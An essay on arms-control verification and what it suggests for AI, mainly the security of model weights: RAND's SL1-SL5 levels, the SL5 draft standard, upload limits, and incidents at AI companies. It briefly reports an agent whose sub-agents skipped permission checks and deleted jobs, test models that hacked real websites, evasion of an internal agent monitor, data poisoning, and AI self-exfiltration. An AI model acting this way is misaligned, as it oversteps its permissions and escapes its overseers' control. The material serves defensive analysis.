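The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of, so the treaty needed inspectors on the ground. The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, which had assembled both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. American inspectors had to tell the two apart without learning the SS-25's secrets.

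Their solution was an X-ray machine called CargoScan at the factory's exit. Soviet officials declared which departing railcars held missiles longer than a set length, and the inspectors confirmed the declarations. The machine then measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to identify an SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant at Magna, Utah.

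The INF Treaty was in force well before the CargoScan system worked. American inspectors reached Votkinsk in July 1988, but the two governments did not agree on the equipment and procedures until December 1989. In March 1990 they argued over whether CargoScan was ready, and a missile left the plant during the dispute. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, calls this a rare low point. Officials agreed on modifications, and the system was running by the end of the month. The staff at Votkinsk included linguists, treaty specialists and contractors from Hughes Technical Services as well as inspectors. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s (Harahan, 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*).

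A change in politics mattered at least as much as the sensor. Soviet leaders had long refused inspections, but in the mid-1980s they concluded that their generals were mainly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Politics also ended the treaty, with the United States complaining of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrawing in 2019, according to NTI's page *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

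### Why arms control is rare

Arms races cost both sides a great deal, and a state can prove that it is complying with an arms limit by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to verify a limit may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise when

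[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where

- λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period;
- τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a programme that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the value that the deal saves, which the watching state can offer as a reward;
- G is what the new weapons would gain the cheat, compared with being caught;
- k is the cost of trying.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. In an invented example where S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, monitoring has to catch at least 22% of attempts if a programme has a 10% chance of success per period, and 63% if the chance is 20%.

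Monitoring also has a ceiling. Above some level of openness, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses to open up that far. If the ceiling in the example is 50%, a deal is possible for the slower programme but not for the faster one. In the model, if this danger didn't exist, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

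Iraq in the 1990s illustrates the problem. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The sites they most needed to see included Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him, at a time when the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. The INF negotiators had the same problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. Burns reports in *Arms Control and Disarmament* that, in later talks on long-range weapons, the US Navy likewise objected to Soviet inspections of its newest submarines. CargoScan reduced the conflict because it measured very little.

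States can sometimes verify a limit without inspections. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Governments could not agree on similar limits for aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Talks on freezing the number of strategic missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then made it possible to count missile silos. Of the arms control cases here, this one best supports Steinhardt's claim.

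The theory explains the test ban less well. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor nuclear tests from outside a country's borders to the standard of 1963, without exposing the country's other secrets, but no comprehensive treaty followed. Coe and Vaynman could reply that monitoring a complete ban also requires detecting very small tests. Van der Vink and Paine offer a simpler explanation, that several US administrations wanted to keep testing. Coe and Vaynman also rely largely on officials' statements to judge how severe the trade-off was, and officials who dislike a treaty have a reason to cite secrecy. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make agreements possible.

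### Methane, fuel economy and food poisoning

The trade-off is milder within a single country, where a regulator can order a company to allow inspections and the company doesn't have to fear invasion. Most of Steinhardt's examples come from domestic regulation.

Satellite detection of methane comes closest to a case where the measuring technology came before the political demand. Methane is invisible, and oil and gas companies long estimated their leaks instead of measuring them. Over the past decade, space agencies, university scientists and private firms have used infrared instruments in orbit to trace large plumes to individual sites. Steinhardt credits this with leading the European Union to set standards for imported fossil fuels. A general political demand still came first, though, since the 1997 Kyoto Protocol already covered methane. Satellites made it possible to hold a particular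 operator responsible, but someone still has to make that operator repair the leak.

US regulators were already measuring exhaust pollution with chassis dynamometers when the 1973 oil embargo made fuel consumption a political issue. A chassis dynamometer is a set of rollers on which a car can drive through a fixed test without moving. Congress set fuel-economy standards in 1975, and engineers at the Environmental Protection Agency and the carmakers could adapt the existing test. This saved time, but Congress acted because of the embargo. Carmakers can cheat on a fixed test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. University researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

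In food safety, political demand preceded genetic sequencing. In 1993 hamburgers contaminated with a strain of *E. coli* made hundreds of Americans ill and killed four children. The Department of Agriculture banned the strain from ground beef the next year, and in 1996 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and state laboratories began comparing bacteria with a form of DNA fingerprinting cruder than sequencing. Public-health microbiologists introduced whole-genome sequencing during the 2010s, which improved the existing system by letting them link scattered patients to one source with more confidence.

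### What carries over to AI

These cases can't show how often a new instrument leads to a rule. People who argue for technical work choose the examples after the fact, and few historians write about a sensor that no government ever used. Ten known successes might come from 20 attempts or from 200, a success rate of 50% or 5%. The cases are better evidence of how technology helps. Satellites made possible an agreement that had failed before, the dynamometer let regulators apply a new law quickly, and sequencing improved enforcement. The test ban shows that decades can pass before a government is willing to use a good instrument.

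AI would be harder to monitor than most of these things. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian. Model weights are closer to cyber weapons. Destroying an SS-20 missile eliminated it, but a company that deletes a model from one server may have copies on others. Large training runs are easier to find, but the same data centres serve ordinary customers and hold commercial secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to restrict a military technology without losing its civilian uses. A monitor modelled on CargoScan would have to identify a forbidden training run while revealing almost nothing else about the site.

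The speed of AI development adds to the difficulty. Seismologists needed about a decade to learn to tell explosions from earthquakes, and neither changed in the meantime. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* could therefore treat technical progress as permanent. But leading AI models change from month to month, so a test that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, and engineers would have to keep revising it for as long as the rule lasted.

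## Engineering studies of how to protect model weights

Once someone has stolen a model's weights, laws and agreements that bind the developer no longer reach everyone who runs the model. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out that thieves can also strip out the model's safety training. Running a stolen model costs little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, then a leading model, and less than half a cent to run a model on a thousand tokens. Information security specialists help governance mainly by keeping the weights in the developer's hands.

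Defined security levels also give officials and companies a common scale. By 2024 several AI companies had promised to protect their models in proportion to the danger, but RAND found that their policies contained no concrete plans for doing so. An official can check a promise to reach a defined level more easily than a promise of "strong security".

### What a weight-security specialist does

Much of the job is reducing the number of ways to reach the weights. A specialist at an AI company finds every copy, moves the copies onto a few monitored servers, and shortens the list of people and programs that can read them. Researchers still have to use the model, so the specialist builds interfaces that let them run or adjust it but not copy it. The security team also investigates unusual access, updates software, reviews suppliers and responds to incidents. At the higher security levels, the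 team tries to steal its own company's weights and hires outsiders to try too.

The work involves a lot of negotiation, because company security teams want better protection without slowing development. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an outline of openings in the field, lists AI hardware, security audits and writing security standards as relevant experience. It suggests tasks such as identifying likely attackers and adapting national-security practices to AI companies.

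Some specialists work outside the AI companies. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes it as a project to prepare AI companies for the strongest state attackers. The task force has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, and its participants include hardware engineers and programme managers. Thiergart advises people to join a company's security team if they can, because those teams will have to install the defences, and advises outsiders to work on what the teams' technical leads say they need.

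### How RAND built its scale

For RAND's 2024 study, Sella Nevo and five co-authors reviewed published evidence and interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities, then listed ways someone might steal weights. They kept a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

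The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. But repeated attempts raise the danger, because if one operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent operations have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

The final list has 38 routes in nine categories:

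| Category | Routes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A weakness deliberately built into a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
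| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on signals that equipment leaks |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery or extortion |

Strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Secure software won't protect model weights if an employee takes a bribe or the company has forgotten about a copy on an unguarded server.

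The authors used the scores to decide which defences each security level needs. If a route scores above 1 for a class of attacker, the defence against it belongs in the level meant to stop that class, or in a lower level if weaker attackers can also use the route. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for state attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook them. The authors then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one fails.

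The scores are most reliable for the weaker attackers. Experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Many of the national-security specialists said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A count of publicly known attacks would therefore understate the danger, and readers can't check much of the evidence behind the two highest levels.

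### What the five levels require

Each security level is defined by the attackers it should stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access logs, sign-in with more than a password, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off personal devices, encryption in transit, outside reviews, security staff always available |
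| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access through interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, occasional integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strong limits on suppliers |

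Confidential computing runs a model in sealed-off hardware and produces cryptographic evidence of which code is running there, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. The same kind of hardware could help outside auditors. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step to take, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

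The study also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all the layers is then 25% with two, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. An attacker with a 90% chance at each layer would still get through all eight 43% of the time. These calculations assume that the layers fail independently, which they won't if one employee holds the keys to several of them.

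Experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, whereas it says systems at the lower levels "can likely" stop the attackers they are designed for. In 2024 it concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national-security agencies.

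### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force has begun to turn that level into engineering requirements. In March 2026 it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), developed with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who have years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

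The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It covers 43 controls in 10 families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. For each control, it reprints NIST's wording and adds what SL5 requires, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change.

Thiergart and colleagues started with these 43 because they take longest to prepare. Builders have to plan a shielded room before construction, and chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory. If a new chip takes three years to develop and a company learns only one year in advance that it will need SL5, it will be two years late however much it spends. The task force wants companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding. Having this option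 is valuable even if some companies never use it.

The design keeps model development on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to a single facility. Computers in these enclaves run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The surrounding rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, entrances with two interlocking doors, and shielding against leaked radio signals. Nobody may use a wireless device there or work alone.

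The AI chips have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Current chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, fall short of this. Blackwell relies on the host's processor to isolate its memory and check its code, and Nvidia does not claim that the chip's protections withstand physical attack. Staff requirements are also strict, with five levels of vetting based on a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances.

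These restrictions would badly damage a business that sells its best model over the internet. The authors intend them instead for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best models would earn more from internal work than from customers. They also expect some of the defences to help contain an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre, but the first draft has no measures designed specifically for that.

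### What a limit on outgoing data achieves

The enclaves' last defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out the reasoning in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are very large files, so a limit makes them slow to steal, though emails and source code are small enough to leak quickly. If the limit is built into the hardware, even an attacker who controls every computer inside cannot exceed it.

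The time needed is

days = 8W ÷ (86,400 × R),

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, R is the limit in bits per second, 8 is the number of bits in a byte and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For 2 terabytes of weights and a limit of 1 megabit per second, this gives 16 trillion bits ÷ 86.4 billion bits a day, or about 185 days. Over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, the same file would leave in 27 minutes. The limit gives the security team months to notice a theft that might otherwise be over before anyone looked. The 1-megabit figure is only an illustration, because Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set a limit that suits its models and its likely attackers.

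Compression shortens the delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that attackers could compress weights to about one bit each and repair some of the damage by retraining the model. If the 2 terabytes hold a trillion weights at 16 bits each, compressing them to one bit each would cut the delay from 185 days to less than 12. A company that sets its limit by the size of the original file would therefore have much less time than it expects.

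How much the limit hinders researchers depends on what they need to take out. One megabit per second allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is more text than any team could read, but large data sets and copies of models would take much longer to transfer. Training across several sites would be especially difficult, because the sites have to exchange corrections to the weights, and a full set can be as large as the weights. At the limit in the example, one uncompressed exchange would take 185 days. Under the draft, staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues admit may make training across distant sites infeasible. Researchers would also lose the ability to write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

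A public service needs far more capacity, because a company can't set the limit below what it has to send its customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day. Sending that much takes an average of 93 megabits per second, which is enough to send out 2 terabytes of weights in two days. A reader of the paper commented that a thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, which the company would surely notice. In practice, the thief could use only the spare capacity the company keeps for busy periods.

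Engineers can tighten the limit by sending out less data. Greenblatt suggests keeping a model's intermediate reasoning and its rejected answers inside the data centre, since users often don't need them. Text also compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes letting the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply outside the protected area.

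These figures help explain a heated dispute among RAND's experts. Some said output limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would be severely disruptive. The first group can be right about an internal research system and the second about a popular chatbot.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place where the company stores the weights. If ten enclaves hold the same model and an attacker controls all of them, each could leak a tenth of the file, and the theft would take 18.5 days instead of 185. The limit also does not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive, or a rival from using the model's legitimate outputs for distillation.

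Securing a model's weights does not protect the ideas behind it, which may fit into a few lines of code or an engineer's memory. In a separate study of how to protect these ideas, RAND identified 44 attack routes and defined another five-level scale.

A treaty might also use bandwidth limits on the connections between groups of chips, so that inspectors could confirm that nobody was combining them for a huge training run. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, notes that a device enforcing such limits would measure only how much data moves and would not read the content. Like the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, it would reveal little beyond what the agreement covers. The settings would differ from those for preventing theft, though, because a ten-hour delay in each exchange might make distributed training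 impractical but would do little to stop someone from stealing a model.

### A data centre that only runs models

Two years after concluding that SL5 was out of reach, RAND published a design for a restricted version. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that would run trained models but not train them, and says they could be built today with proven technologies. This is compatible with RAND's earlier conclusion because a data centre that performs one fixed task is much easier to protect than a company's whole research operation.

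The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, each with as few functions as possible, so breaking into one part should give an attacker little help in reaching the next. Data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction, connect some of the parts. A diode on an incoming line could deliver questions to a model but could not carry its weights back along that line. Answers still have to leave, so the outgoing path needs its own protection. Engineers would use formal methods on the most important components, proving mathematically that each one meets its specification. A proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it doesn't cover threats that the specification left out.

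Operators would have limited outside connections and restricted physical access, and they could not freely change the software. RAND accepts that these limits make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim that the facilities can be built has not yet been tested in a working data centre.

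### Cost, lead time and what remains unknown

Published cost estimates are rough. IFP, a think tank, published a proposal for a national effort to make SL5 possible, written by researchers who helped develop the RAND scale. They estimate that full-scale secure facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but they give no breakdown. They recommend starting with a feasibility study, then building small pilots that only run models, and then building at full scale. The government would coordinate the effort over two to three years.

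In May 2025 Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably about three years late. The draft standard's target of 2028 or 2029 falls after that window.

The financial cost may be easier to meet than the demands on staff. Thiergart described US security clearances as too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign nationals in technical jobs. Dividing information into compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much, and few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help. They also don't know whether companies in California and Illinois may lawfully monitor employees as closely as the draft requires.

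Their other open questions are more technical. Data brought in from outside could contain hidden attacks on the models, and the authors say current methods can't reliably detect them. They are unsure whether any long-distance connection between sites can withstand a state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. Suitable chips may not arrive in time. The draft would also let a company certify its own buildings, and the authors ask whether that certificate would mean much. Each question is a possible project for an engineer.

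In the earlier formula for the value of one more worker, these studies help most with estimating I, the improvement that a technical piece would bring. The bandwidth calculation, for instance, gives an improvement from minutes to months under stated assumptions. The studies help much less with A, the chance that an institution acts. The IFP proposal predicts that companies will spend too little on security, because others would bear much of the harm from a theft and a company that spends heavily alone may fall behind its rivals.

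Two steps by NIST suggest some official interest, though neither obliges a company to build anything. An agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop in July included talks on the SL5 overlay and a RAND standard for SL3. That month NIST also released its draft analysis of data-centre security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out the Trump administration's call for new technical standards.

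Agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote several of them. The task force adopted RAND's scale, and people who wrote that scale also wrote the IFP proposal. Someone outside this group would have to test whether a finished facility resists attack. The IFP proposal recommends quarterly mock attacks by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using techniques that commercial testers cannot reproduce. A successful mock attack would reveal a definite weakness, but a failed one would be weaker evidence of security, since a foreign agency might have methods that the testers lack and years to use them.

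## Incidents and outside reviews of security at AI companies

Security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* on December 4, 2026 found that OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep criminals away from their model weights, but not a skilled and determined foreign government. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Reuters carried the story but could not verify it independently. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

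Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low, because an outsider can miss weaknesses known only to staff as easily as secret defences. In early 2026 a staff member of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. But *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic already knew of more severe ones.

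Anthropic's own account is close to RAND's. In August 2026 the company published a 186-page risk report, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises from a security specialist's point of view. Anthropic designed its current ASL-3 protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop either. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label, separate from RAND's SL3. The two cover similar attackers, but SL3 also covers disgruntled employees, so a company that can't stop its most capable insiders might well fall just short of SL3.

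The August report lists ten controls on access to the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval, a ban on running unapproved programs, and a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. Several of these match what RAND recommends at SL3 or above. But Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the bandwidth limit covers every copy of the weights.

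The company also expects security to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state hackers had over individuals. If that advantage is shrinking, a company that stays at level 3 will be safe from fewer attackers each year.

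### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is more specific than the promises that RAND criticised in 2024. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| When models can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
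| Help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research on extreme security; full records of internal AI development | Security roughly at SL4, set by the strongest attackers outside any credible agreement |

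A company at or just below SL3 would fall about one level short of the recommendations in the last two rows. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its previous policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if one developer paused to add protections while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Some of its commitments now apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

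In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. The models could reach that capability months before the company meets this goal, and Anthropic does not promise in the roadmap that the improvements will be enough to meet SL4.

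Progress on stronger measures has been mixed. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October its engineers had built prototype research environments with extreme security and were working in them to measure the loss of productivity, but they had not added matching physical protection. The company planned to put systems that only run models into isolated environments soon, an approach similar to RAND's 2026 design.

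### Known thefts and intrusions

Most well-documented cases do not involve a leading model's weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Ding's job gave him access to the material, so he did not need advanced hacking. According to the US Justice Department's 2024 indictment, he copied it into a notes application on a company laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The uploads began in May 2022, and Google did not discover them for more than a year.

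Attackers can also reach AI companies through their suppliers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill* reports that hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The theft was part of a wave of attacks on the software that AI developers share. Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest of these attacks to North Korea.

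In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks the key also worked for Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. But it learned from an outsider's tip, after this route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

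Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that in September, participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies run such programmes to find security holes before criminals do, so the break-in is better evidence of a weakness than of harm.

These cases support RAND's warning about unguarded routes, but they reveal much less about how often foreign governments succeed.

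### Thefts that nobody notices

Someone who steals a model's weights by copying them leaves the original files in place, so the company may not notice. Suppose, for illustration, that companies notice 90% of thefts by criminals but only 10% of thefts by states. If criminals had stolen weights three times, the chance that every theft went unnoticed would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. For three thefts by states, it would be 0.9³, or 73%. The absence of known thefts would then be strong evidence that criminals had not stolen weights three times, but almost no evidence that states had not.

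Nobody knows the real detection rates, but some events inside Anthropic suggest they may be low. One employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover this employee's work. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out because of the damage, which a careful thief would have avoided. It believes the agent made an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check.

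In another case, Anthropic's test models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. As thezvi points out, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old records. Both cases show that a leading developer can overlook serious events on its own computers, though neither involved stolen weights, which a company may watch more closely than its test environments.

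Even detected thefts may not become public. A company may prefer to keep quiet for the sake of its customers and investors, and an intelligence agency may want to hide how it found out. A policy proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June would class the unauthorised copying or malicious alteration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A shared definition makes incidents easier to count, but the count would still exclude undetected thefts.

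### Whether stolen weights still matter

A rival may be able to copy a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing its weights. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used industrial-scale distillation campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic made similar accusations that month against several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek.

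Open-weight models are also close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in hacking ability. If anyone can download a comparable model within half a year, a security specialist who prevents the theft of a closed model denies the thief only a temporary advantage.

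This weakens the case for security less if the theft happens early. Raschka's figure compares open models with closed models that the public can use, but companies use new models internally before they release them. Suppose a company uses a model for two months before release, and an open model matches it three months after release. Someone who steals the weights on the first day of internal use is five months ahead of the open models, but stealing them three months after release gains almost nothing.

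In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Customers can't distil Model 2 because they can't query it. It is less clear how much a thief would gain from stealing it. On Anthropic's general index of ability, thezvi estimates that Model 2 was ahead by about a month of progress. A rival laboratory would care more about its result on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own past research, where it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

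A head start of a few months can matter a great deal to defenders. According to 80,000 Hours' career review *AI security*, Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and gave it first to a small group of partners so that they could repair important software. In their first month with it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in the previous year. Anthropic released a public version eight weeks after the announcement. Anyone who had stolen the weights during those weeks could have searched for the same flaws while many were still unfixed.

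Companies also hold secrets that people can't yet get from open models. On December 2 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. An adversary who stole those discoveries might be able to read messages it had already intercepted and stored. Limits on outgoing bandwidth would do little to prevent such a theft, so other parts of a specialist's work, such as controlling who can see what, would matter more.

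Distillation and weight theft are partly substitutes, so better protection against one makes the other more attractive. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to improve a model's performance at high-risk tasks. To prevent this, it summarises its model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase the text between the steps of a task. When its researchers trained other models on the altered transcripts, the gains in coding and hacking clearly fell, but the results in biology were mixed. The company calls these defences "not yet highly robust". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more worthwhile as such defences improve. Attackers may therefore be running large distillation campaigns today because distillation is cheap, not because they lack interest in the weights.

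Sabotage is a separate danger that the open-weight gap does not affect, because a saboteur wants to change a model that other people rely on and has no use for a free copy of a similar one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an attacker who poisons training data so that the finished model secretly serves the attacker's goals. If a military or a software company then used the model, the attacker could influence its decisions or code. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This check would detect weights that were swapped or altered after training, but not training data that was corrupted beforehand.

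International agreements also depend on security. Two governments might agree to stop training above a certain level, but neither could rely on the deal if the other could steal a more advanced model or tamper with the devices that check compliance. 80,000 Hours argues that without such assurance, the United States and China may keep racing because neither can trust the other to stop. An agreement could also make security easier. Anthropic's policy says that developers bound by a credible regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This part of the case depends on governments signing such an agreement, and the history of arms control suggests the chance of that is modest.

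### Whether companies would pay for it anyway

Model weights are valuable, and the companies that own them have plenty of money. In November 2026, Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies. If companies will fill these posts anyway, a specialist who takes one may have little counterfactual impact.

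But the IFP proposal predicts that companies will spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. In an invented example, a defence costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a theft by 5 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $4 billion, the defence saves it $200 million on average, so a company that counts only its own losses won't buy it. If the same theft would cost everyone else another $16 billion, the total average saving is $1 billion, more than three times the price. A law could require the defence, or an engineer could find a way to provide it for $150 million, in which case the company would buy it out of self-interest.

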